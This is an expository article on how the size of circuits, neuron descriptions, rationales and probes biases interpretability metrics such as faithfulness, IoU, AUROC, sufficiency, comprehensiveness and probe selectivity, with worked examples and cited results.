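Circuits that pass can still differ from each other because of size. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same pruning threshold for rare and common words, but in the four larger models this produced somewhat larger circuits for rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer groups reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common groups reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers suspect that this gap reflects the difference in circuit size, not a more general mechanism for rare words. A second task, on subject–verb agreement, supports this explanation. In that task, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and circuits for more common words had the advantage in four of the five models.

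Besides requiring random circuits to be connected, researchers could compare a circuit with same-size circuits found for a different task or by a competing method. These baselines are much harder to beat, and losing to one would be informative.

### How many edges does a given score require?

The remaining option is to fix the faithfulness and compare sizes. Hsu and colleagues set a target of f = 1 and find that CD-T reaches it with fewer attention heads than an earlier gradient method on all three tasks. They also find that circuits found by hand are more faithful than either method's circuits of the same size. However, a circuit can reach exactly 1 by coincidence if the effects of the helpful and harmful heads it leaves out cancel.

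Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 small at several targets. Elimadi trained both for another billion tokens from the same starting point. The standard version trained on ordinary text. The robust version also trained against an attack that nudged the numerical representations of the words so as to make its predictions worse. Both versions got more than 99% of IOI sentences right. Elimadi then ranked the model's 32,491 edges with EAP-IG, kept the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all of them, and recorded the first size on this grid that reached each target:

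| Faithfulness target | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Edges, robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit at 70%, and the two models tie at 80% and 85%. The robust model's circuit is four times smaller at 90% and eight times smaller at 95%. The standard model scores higher on the area under the faithfulness curve, with 0.87 against 0.60 for the robust model.

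The standard model has the larger area because Elimadi calculated it on a logarithmic scale. (The area is not an average, so a perfect curve would score about 10.4.) On that scale, 60% of the axis lies below 512 edges, or 1.6% of the graph, where neither model's circuit scores above 0.73. Circuits of 64 edges or fewer have negative scores, meaning they do worse than the fully ablated model. The standard model's entire lead comes from these small, low-scoring circuits, and above 512 edges the robust model is ahead. On MIB's linear scale, the same measurements reverse the order, with an average of 0.944 for the standard model and 0.964 for the robust one.

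Elimadi argues that anything below 85% doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit, and so treats the edge counts at 90% and 95% as the real comparison. This seems reasonable, but the edge count at a fixed target can change a lot with a small change in score, because the curves are nearly flat at the top. The standard model scores 0.87 with 1,000 edges, 0.89 with 2,000 and 0.90 with 4,000. If its score at 2,000 edges had been 0.01 higher, its edge count at the 90% target would have halved.

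The grid of circuit sizes is coarse too. A count of 4,000 means that the curve crossed the target somewhere above 2,000 and at or below 4,000, so the fourfold gap at 90% could be anywhere from about two to eight, and the eightfold gap at 95% from four to sixteen. Faithfulness also sometimes falls as edges are added. The robust model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges, drops to 0.92 with 4,000 and recovers to 0.98 with 8,000. If we instead used the size from which faithfulness *stays* above 95%, the counts would be 8,000 for the robust model and 16,000 for the standard one, a twofold gap.

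The finding that robust models need fewer edges looks more solid than the size of the difference. Elimadi trained six robust versions with attacks of different strengths, and all six needed fewer edges than the standard model at both the 90% and 95% targets. A robust model trained on a different collection of text also needed fewer, with 1,000 edges against 4,000 at 90% and 2,000 against 8,000 at 95%. These results all concern one small model and one task.

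On the year-range task, Elimadi found that the robust model again needed fewer edges at 95% (2,000 against 8,000), but did not count this as evidence because the robust model was worse at the task. It scored 0.44 against 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no useful signal. Faithfulness is measured relative to each model's own performance, so a model that does a task badly may need only a small circuit to match that performance. Comparing circuit sizes across models makes sense only if the models are about equally good at the task.

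### Which unit to count

Each of these comparisons assumes that everyone measures size the same way. Elimadi counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, while Bayat Makou and colleagues count 11,467 in Pythia-160m, although the two models have the same number of layers and heads. Almost all of the difference arises because an attention head uses its input in three ways (as a query, a key and a value), and the larger total has a separate edge for each. A circuit of 1,000 edges is 3.1% of the GPT-2 small graph and 8.7% of the Pythia-160m graph, so on MIB's scale it would fall at a different point on the curve for each.

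Counting components instead of edges hides differences in their size. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has about 4.7 million weights, roughly 24 times as many as an attention head, which has about 197,000. A circuit of ten heads has the same number of nodes as a random set of eight heads and two MLPs, but the random set has more than five times as many weights. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by using only attention heads, but their unit still changes between tasks. Their 0.4% for IOI is a share of heads at particular positions in the sentence, while their 5.5% for year ranges is a share of whole heads, so the IOI circuit isn't necessarily fourteen times smaller in any useful sense.

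No single unit of circuit size is right for every purpose. The number of components is a fair guide to how much a person has to study, while edge counts suit more precise claims about where information flows. Weight counts are more useful for measuring how much of the network is involved.

It seems clearly wrong to measure a circuit's size in one unit and score the circuit in another. Many studies find a circuit made of edges, then test it by keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a component has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three of them, the test keeps all 100 active, but only three are counted in the reported size. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored their circuits both ways and found that keeping all the outgoing edges, rather than only those in the circuit, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

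## Do broader descriptions of neurons score better?

Interpretability researchers also describe single neurons in words, such as "pets" or "sports fields". A description's breadth is the share of inputs it applies to. Broader descriptions cover more of the inputs on which a neuron fires, and several popular metrics either reward this coverage or barely penalise descriptions that are too broad.

### Scoring a description

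Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all existing scoring methods compare the same two lists, and they call this framework NeuronEval. One list records how strongly the neuron fires on each input in a test set. The other records whether the described concept is present in each input, according to human raters, existing labels or another model. Some metrics need yes-or-no values, so researchers count the neuron as firing only on the inputs where it fires most strongly, such as the top 5%.

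Their example is a neuron that fires only on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of pet pictures that a description covers, and precision is the share of covered pictures that show pets. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

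| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

"Pet" has the same recall as "animal" and the same precision as "dog" and "cat". Of the three metrics, only IoU gives "pet" the highest score on its own. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

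A common way to check a description is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. The neuron fires on all of these inputs, so the share that fits measures only recall. In the example, raters would see the dogs and the cat but never the bear, so they couldn't discover that "animal" is too broad. The description "picture" would get a perfect score too. The practice is popular partly because it needs fewer labels. Most other metrics need labels for the whole test set, and most of those inputs don't contain the concept. Some papers call the same share precision because they treat the neuron as a predictor of the concept, rather than the reverse.

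### Two tests with altered labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which metrics can detect a bad description by damaging the labels for a neuron's correct concept in two ways. The Missing Labels Test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which simulates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels roughly doubles, which simulates a description that is too broad. A reliable metric should give the damaged labels a lower score than the original labels in both tests.

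They ran the tests on real neurons in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The simulated neurons fired on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A metric passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in over 90% of cases. Five of the 18 metrics passed:

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve), F1, IoU |
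| Miss descriptions that are too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC, correlation with top-and-random sampling |
| Miss descriptions that are too narrow | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUROC, difference in mean activation |
| Miss both | Accuracy, rank correlation (with or without top-and-random sampling) |
| Borderline | Inverse AUPRC, weighted pointwise mutual information |

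The "inverse" metrics swap the roles of the neuron and the concept.

Errors in real descriptions aren't random, so the researchers repeated the Extra Labels Test with extra labels from the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same metrics failed, but some failed less badly. AUROC dropped for 52% of neurons, compared with 17% when the extra labels were random, possibly because a real category often more than doubles the number of labels. Recall never dropped in either version.

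A metric that fails a test can still be useful for some purposes. In a separate experiment on neurons with known functions, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest at 0.88. Precision (0.80) nearly matched IoU (0.81), while recall scored only 0.67. Most of the incorrect descriptions were probably unrelated to the neuron's function, and precision is good at ruling those out.

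### Why rare neurons cause trouble

AUROC barely penalizes overly broad descriptions of neurons that rarely fire, because false alarms barely raise the false positive rate. If a neuron fires on a share γ of inputs and a description covers all of those inputs plus equally many others, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 whatever γ is, but AUROC falls by only γ / (2(1 − γ)). This drop is 0.056 for a neuron that fires on 10% of inputs and 0.0005 for one that fires on 0.1%.

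Top-and-random sampling has a different problem. To save money, researchers score a description on a small sample, half of it drawn from the neuron's strongest activations and half drawn at random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs of each kind. Only the random half can expose a description as too broad, and only if it happens to include an input that the description wrongly covers. If the description wrongly covers a share γ of all inputs, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − γ)^25. This simple formula reproduces their simulation almost exactly:

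| Neuron fires on | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of drawing a wrongly covered input | 93% | 22% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Simulated runs in which correlation fell | 93% | 23% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers calculated correlation on the full data instead, it fell in every run. They point out that oversampling strong activations is fine if reweighting corrects for it. But reweighting removes the bias only on average. Most samples of 25 random inputs for a rare neuron would still contain no false alarm, so the corrected score would be very noisy.

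### Longer formulas

IoU passes both tests, but a search that optimises it can still favour size. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described the neurons of an image model with logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their search starts with single concepts, adds one term at a time and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. For 512 neurons, the mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten concepts. In a language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another, scores were still rising past 30 terms.

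One neuron had the single-concept label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-term formula raised the IoU to 0.12, and a ten-term formula raised it to 0.17 by including pitches, courts and baseball fields and excluding football fields and railings. This looks like a real improvement, since "sports fields" describes the neuron better than "bullring".

However, the score would have risen anyway. The search keeps shorter formulas among its candidates, so allowing more terms can never lower the best score. A new term also needs little accuracy to raise a low IoU. Adding "OR x" raises IoU whenever the ratio of new hits to new false alarms exceeds the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, a term that adds 6 hits and 100 false alarms is an improvement. Such a term is better than chance, since these neurons count as firing on only 0.5% of pixels, but few people would want it in an explanation. *Guaranteed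 Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) notes that the maximum IoU would converge to 1 if formulas could be arbitrarily long.

Mu and Andreas inspected the ten-term formulas of 128 neurons to see whether the added terms were meaningful. They judged that 69% were meaningful combinations and that 31% included unrelated concepts. In 28 of the 88 meaningful formulas, the words had no obvious connection. For example, they interpreted "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails. That may be right, but people are good at finding connections between words, and the inspection had no comparison with formulas fitted to random activations. There is better evidence in their finding that the image model was more accurate when neurons with a high IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31), and that this relationship strengthened as formulas grew longer.

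*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) compared one-concept labels with three-term formulas for neurons in four image models. The formula had a higher IoU than the one-concept label for at least 99.8% of neurons in every model. The paper proposed a different metric, detection accuracy, which is the share of images containing the concept in which the neuron fires on it. The formula scored higher on this metric for only 43% to 61% of neurons.

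Detection accuracy is a kind of precision, though, so it has the opposite bias. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose among the search's best formulas, about 86% of neurons in one model got a single concept, and the scores became less predictive of the model's accuracy. Using it only to decide when to stop adding terms worked better. Detection accuracy also seems to favor concepts that fill the whole image, because a neuron's activation is more likely to overlap them somewhere.

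La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) later made the missing comparison with random activations in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They ran the search on untrained networks and got formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which they treat as the default when a neuron recognises nothing in particular. They then divided the activations of trained neurons into five ranges. The weakest range got these default formulas 93% of the time but had the highest mean IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest range.

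This is probably because chance overlap grows with coverage. Two unrelated masks have an expected IoU of about 0.25 if each covers 40% of the pixels, but only about 0.0025 if each covers 0.5%. So IoU scores are comparable only between neurons that fire about equally often. A fair test of a long formula would be to run the same search on randomly placed activations of the same size and measure how much of the gain remains.

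Even a formula with the best possible score can contain a term that the data cannot test. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". It appears to describe a neuron that ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has none. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same IoU without the untested claim.

### Features of language models

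Much current work describes the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which represent a language model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. One language model writes a description of each feature, and another predicts from the description where the feature fires. AUROC and top-and-random sampling work least well on these features because they fire rarely.

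*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score, because random text rarely contains the word. The problem worsens as autoencoders grow, because their features become sparser and more specific.

A popular test called detection has both weaknesses. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) define it as having a language model sort texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. The score is the AUROC on top-activating texts against random ones. One remedy is to use harder negatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test set that includes up to 50 texts per feature where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Texts containing "stop" without "don't"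 would be negatives of this kind, and a model given too broad a description would misclassify them. The test set also draws its positives from across the range of activations, not just the top.

Another remedy is to generate new text from the description and check whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, described as web development instructions. Text generated from that description didn't activate the feature, but text generated from a narrower description, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. However, this method tests precision, so a description that was too narrow would pass easily. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on real text, then combining the two into an F1 score.

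Scoring can also penalise breadth directly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs an automated judge to give 3 points for a "useful but moderately broad explanation" and 1 for an "unusably broad label", and warns it about words like "things" and "terms". This should remove many empty descriptions. But the judge is given only texts that activate the feature, so it cannot tell whether a broad description is wrong or the feature really is broad.

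The size of the test items can also matter. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines fuzzing, a test in which a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In 1,001 stored runs from Neuronpedia, texts that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average, while non-activating texts had 3.6. A rule that ignored the description and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 84% for the language models. This rule required knowing how many marks the non-activating texts had, but a version without that information still reached about 90%.

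Chen found no sign that the two language models were using the number of marks, and removing this cue did not change the score of the one model tested this way, so the published scores are not necessarily worthless. The results undermine the idea that 84% is good in absolute terms, but they don't show that a better-scoring feature has a worse description. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get without using the description, which would serve the same purpose as a size-matched random baseline for circuits.

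Small score differences between sets of features deserve similar caution. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, for one metric on the small model Pythia-160M, 59% of the variation in scores came from which activating examples the researchers happened to draw, and less than 7% came from the type of SAE.

Matching groups of features on how often they fire can hide a real difference between the groups. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether stable features in a model of protein structure are easier to interpret than unstable ones. It found no difference between groups matched on firing frequency, but the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature was clearly interpretable. The researchers then sampled evenly across three lower-frequency bands, where an earlier measure had suggested that the difference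 was concentrated.

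## Do explanations that mark more of the input score better?

Some explanations mark parts of the input instead of describing the model's internals. An attribution method scores every word or pixel by how much it mattered to the model's answer. A rationale is a selection of words that supposedly led to the answer. The standard tests of whether these explanations are faithful tend to favour those that mark more of the input.

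### Keeping and deleting the marked words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales, define two scores. Both start from the probability m(x) that the model gives its answer when it sees the full text x. With r for the rationale:

- **Sufficiency** is m(x) − m(r), the probability lost when the model sees only the rationale. Lower is better.
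- **Comprehensiveness** is m(x) − m(x∖r), the probability lost when the model sees everything except the rationale. Higher is better.

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a film review is positive, and gives "positive" 50% when the text is empty:

| Marked text | Confidence on marked text only | Confidence on the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five key words | 90% | 65% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
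| Half the review, including those words | 94% | 55% | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| The whole review | 95% | 50% | 0 | 0.45 |

Marking more of the input improves both scores, even though the five words are the most useful explanation. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) point out in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that a rationale can do well on both even if it contains many irrelevant words. In the extreme case, the rationale is the entire text.

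A rationale can score better on sufficiency than the whole text. Sufficiency falls below zero when the rationale leaves out words that count against the answer, much as a circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1. One attribution method in ERASER had an average sufficiency of −0.154 on a set of yes/no questions.

### Fixing the length

The obvious remedy is to make every method mark the same amount of the input. DeYoung and colleagues cut off each ranking of tokens at the average length of the human rationales for that dataset. They also average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and call this the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They report the same averages for random rankings for comparison.

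Sufficiency scores, where lower is better, need to be compared with the scores of random rankings. LIME alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the answer. On film reviews, it scored 0.093 and random rankings scored 0.330, so LIME clearly finds useful words. On a fact-checking dataset, ranking words by the model's attention weights scored 0.122, close to LIME's score on film reviews, but random rankings also scored 0.122. On a dataset of sentence pairs, attention weights scored 0.583, which was worse than the 0.487 for random rankings.

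The same percentage can still mean very different amounts of text. ERASER's medical articles average 4,761 tokens, so the top 1% is about 48 tokens. Its shortest texts average 16 tokens, so even the top 5% is less than one token. The same ranking on the same model could also get quite different AOPC scores depending on which percentages are used. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies the effect of removing attention layers from language models, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, which average 30% of the text, compared with 17% for ERASER's levels.

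A deletion curve doesn't require choosing levels, because deletion continues until nothing is left. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses this test on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, replacing the sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, highest-ranked first, and tracking the probability of the original output. A smaller area under the curve is better. The paper's graph-based method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets. Every method eventually deletes the whole prompt, so marking more gives no advantage and the score depends on the order. But if the curve counts sentences rather than words, a method that ranks long sentences first will delete more text early on.

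Matching explanations by size is harder when they come in different forms. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. The top-ranked item contains one token in the first form, two in the second and usually more in the third. To match the forms, the researchers counted the unique tokens in the top phrase pairs and let the other forms mark the same number. They also added a random baseline of the same average size. After matching, single tokens did better on comprehensiveness and phrase pairs did better on sufficiency, perhaps because whole phrases look more like ordinary text than scattered words do.

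A recent test on language models shows how badly things can go without matching. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a version of sufficiency that has no cut-off. It keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, then measures how close the model's output stays to the original (higher is better). A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more words. These are some of the results for Llama on film reviews:

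| Attribution method | Average number of words kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat all six established methods that Huang and Chan tested. To correct this, they raise a method's scores to the power that brings their average to a chosen target. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 keep 29% of the words on average. Their square roots (0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1) keep 45%, with the words in the same order of importance. They repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

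With this correction, random scores ranked last on the film reviews for both Llama and Mistral. Attention weights and value zeroing, which had the two lowest raw scores, ranked in the top two for both models.

On the corrected version of comprehensiveness, averaged over five datasets, random scores still beat three methods on one model and two on the other. On sufficiency, most methods beat random scores only when they kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context or the methods ranked the wrong words highest.

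### Correcting for the model

An empty rationale can score well on sufficiency. Carton and colleagues studied Wikipedia comments in which people had marked any personal attacks. A harmless comment has nothing to mark, so its rationale is empty. Their model predicts "no attack" even when given no text, so the empty rationale preserves its prediction. For one harmless comment, the empty rationale scored 0.971 on their version of sufficiency, where 1 is the best score.

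Their solution is to divide by the "null difference", which is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence in the same answer on an empty one. Apart from some clipping to keep scores between 0 and 1, the normalized scores are:

normalized sufficiency = (m(r) − m(empty)) / (m(x) − m(empty))

normalized comprehensiveness = (m(x) − m(x∖r)) / (m(x) − m(empty))

The first has the same form as the faithfulness score f for circuits, and higher is now better for both. In the film example, the five key words score 0.89 and 0.67, half the review scores 0.98 and 0.89, and the whole review scores exactly 1 on both. So normalizing corrects for the model's default answer but not for size. It did show that the rationales for the harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text.

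To detect padding, Carton and colleagues delete random words from the rationale, a few at a time, and return them to the rest of the text. If sufficiency falls slowly, the rationale contains unnecessary words. Comprehensiveness then helps to show whether those words are redundant or irrelevant. If comprehensiveness falls quickly, the returned words were enough to support the answer by themselves, so the rationale was redundant. If it also falls slowly, the words were probably irrelevant. Human rationales for film reviews and personal attacks looked redundant, which is a much milder fault than padding.

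Comparisons between models have a different problem, which Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate with two models that each add up four inputs. The first gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1 when all the inputs are present. A perfect attribution method deletes the inputs in order of weight:

- The first model's output falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75.
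- The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90.

These averages are the AOPC for comprehensiveness. Both models' explanations are exactly right, but the first model gets a lower score because it relies on more of its input.

Edin and colleagues correct this by finding the highest and lowest AOPC that any order of deletion could produce for a given model and text:

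normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

With this correction, both toy models score 1. The correction also matters for real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared raw scores across models.

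Normalizing often changed which model looked most faithful, but it rarely changed the order of attribution methods within a model. The rank correlation between raw and normalized scores (1 means an identical order) fell as low as 0.25 when ranking models, but was always at least 0.81 when ranking methods. Researchers comparing methods on a single model can therefore probably skip normalizing.

It also takes a lot of computation. A text of ten words has 3.6 million possible deletion orders, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search for longer texts. With their usual settings, a text of 100 words takes about 50,000 runs of the model, compared with 100 for plain AOPC. For one news dataset, they had to make the search 200 times wider.

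### Larger objects are easier to hit

For images, researchers can check whether an attribution map highlights the object that the model is supposed to recognise. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, measure the share μ of a map's positive relevance that falls inside a box drawn around the object. A map that spreads relevance evenly over the picture gets a μ equal to the object's share of the image. They therefore also report a weighted version, which multiplies μ by the size of the image divided by the size of the box:

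| | Object fills 50% of the image | Object fills 5% |
|---|---|---|
| μ of an even map | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| μ of a map with 60% of its relevance on the object | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weighted score of the 60% map | 1.2 | 12 |
| Highest possible weighted score | 2 | 20 |

An unweighted score of 0.6 is barely better than chance for the large object but twelve times chance for the small one. Weighting shows this difference, but it has the same bias as dividing recall by coverage, because small objects then dominate the average. Moving 4% of the relevance onto the small object raises its weighted score by 0.8, whereas the same increase for the large object requires moving 40%.

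An alternative is to rescale μ as (μ − s) / (1 − s), where s is the object's share of the image, so that chance is 0 and a perfect map is 1 for every object. The 60% map would then score 0.20 on the large object and 0.58 on the small one.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, an even map gets a μ of 0.547 and the best method gets 0.714. Guided Backprop, a method that traces the model's output back to the pixels, ranks second on μ with 0.710 but sixth on the weighted score. A variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rises from sixth to second. These changes don't depend on the exact weighting. If we count only objects that fill up to a quarter of the image, the LRP variant also ranks second on unweighted μ (0.368) and Guided Backprop sixth (0.312).

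All of these scores rest on the assumption that the model relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by covering either the object or the background, and covering the object lowered the model's score more. But an accurate map would still get a low score for any image where the model relies on the background.

### How much text do readers need?

Many systems that produce rationales are designed to find the shortest text that preserves the model's answer, on the theory that short rationales are easier to understand. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this by training a model to produce rationales of any chosen length. They showed crowd workers rationales containing between 10% and 50% of the words in 100 film reviews and asked them to guess whether each review was positive. Other workers saw randomly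 chosen text of the same length.

Workers shown 10% of a review's words were right 61% of the time with rationales and 63% of the time with random text. Rationales beat random text by about three F1 points at 20% and about ten at 40%. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off. Earlier studies of the same reviews had mostly used 10–30% of the text, which may be too little.

Some of the improvement came from length alone. On negative reviews, going from 10% to 50% of the words raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.70 for random text and from 0.61 to 0.78 for rationales. Without the random baseline, a comparison of rationales of different lengths would have exaggerated the benefit of the longer ones. Cutting every rationale to 10% would not have solved this, because it would have removed a real benefit. The study covers only film reviews and one way of producing rationales. It measured accuracy and confidence but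 not reading time, so it suggests a minimum useful length more than an ideal one.

### What deletion does to the input

Deletion tests become harder to interpret as they delete more of the input. A review with half its words missing looks unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's confidence may drop because the text is strange rather than because evidence is missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that altered inputs should still resemble the training data.

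This problem probably favours long rationales on both of ERASER's scores. The comprehensiveness test deletes the rationale. If the rationale is long, this removes a lot of text, and any confusion that causes counts in the rationale's favour. The sufficiency test deletes everything except the rationale, so it removes more text when the rationale is short, and any confusion that causes counts against the rationale.

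One solution is to train the model on incomplete inputs. When Carton and colleagues trained a model on rationales alone, it was more accurate on rationales than a model trained on full texts in four of six datasets. This suggests some rationales look insufficient partly because the model wasn't trained on incomplete inputs.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) made retraining into a standard test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). Researchers delete the pixels that a method ranks highest in each image, train a new model on the remaining pixels, and measure how far accuracy falls. However, as *GANMEX* (2020) notes, ROAR tests a series of new models, so it indicates which features are useful in the dataset more than which ones the original model used.

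Retraining also makes the shape of the deleted area very important. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random deletion on photographs of birds. With half of each image deleted, the retrained model was 71% accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. Deleting a rectangle covering 10% of the image lowered accuracy more than deleting scattered pixels covering 70%, presumably because a model can fill in isolated gaps from neighbouring pixels. A random baseline for images therefore has to match the shape of the marked area as well as its size.

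Attribution methods can score better without becoming more faithful. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps, which makes the marked areas more compact but cannot add information about the model. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

It may be better to train the original model on incomplete inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness, so a test that masks words is valid only if the model saw masked text during training. Such a test would not be valid for most existing language models.

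When language models write long answers, deletion can also have too little effect. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a test that removes selected sentences from a prompt and checks whether the new output still supports the original claim. Removing the sentences had a limited effect for every attribution method, because the model could write plausible text from memory. A small effect could therefore mean that the method chose the wrong sentences or that the model could answer without them. Running the model with none of the source text would help distinguish these cases. If the output still supports the claim, removing any selection of sentences would probably have little effect.

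## Do stronger probes, wider dictionaries and more concepts make a model look more interpretable?

Size can also confound a score when the measuring tool grows but the model being measured does not. Interpretability researchers often train a second, smaller model on a network's activations and treat its success as a property of the network. A more capable second model succeeds more often, partly because it computes more of the answer itself.

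### Probes that learn random labels

A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of a text from a network's activations, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. Researchers take high accuracy as evidence that the network represents the property. But if the activations preserve the whole input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the 45 real part-of-speech tags. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as a number. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus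 its accuracy on the control task. These are results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

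Replacing the linear probe with one that has a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by more than 20 on the random ones. If a paper reported only accuracy on the real tags, readers would be unable to tell that its probe was big enough to memorise most of a dictionary of words and their tags.

A probe's power depends on more than its number of weights. The last two probes have the same number of weights (ignoring bias terms), because both reduce the activations to ten numbers and then convert those into tags. The only difference is that the probe with the hidden layer sets negative numbers to zero, which adds almost 17 points on the random tags.

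A stronger probe sometimes finds information that a simpler one misses. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. Among probes tuned for selectivity, the one with two hidden layers reached 92.8% accuracy and the simplest reached 91.0%, although the simplest was more selective (7.9 against 3.0). They conclude that ELMo contains some information about syntax that the simplest probe can't extract. Always choosing the most selective probe would miss this information.

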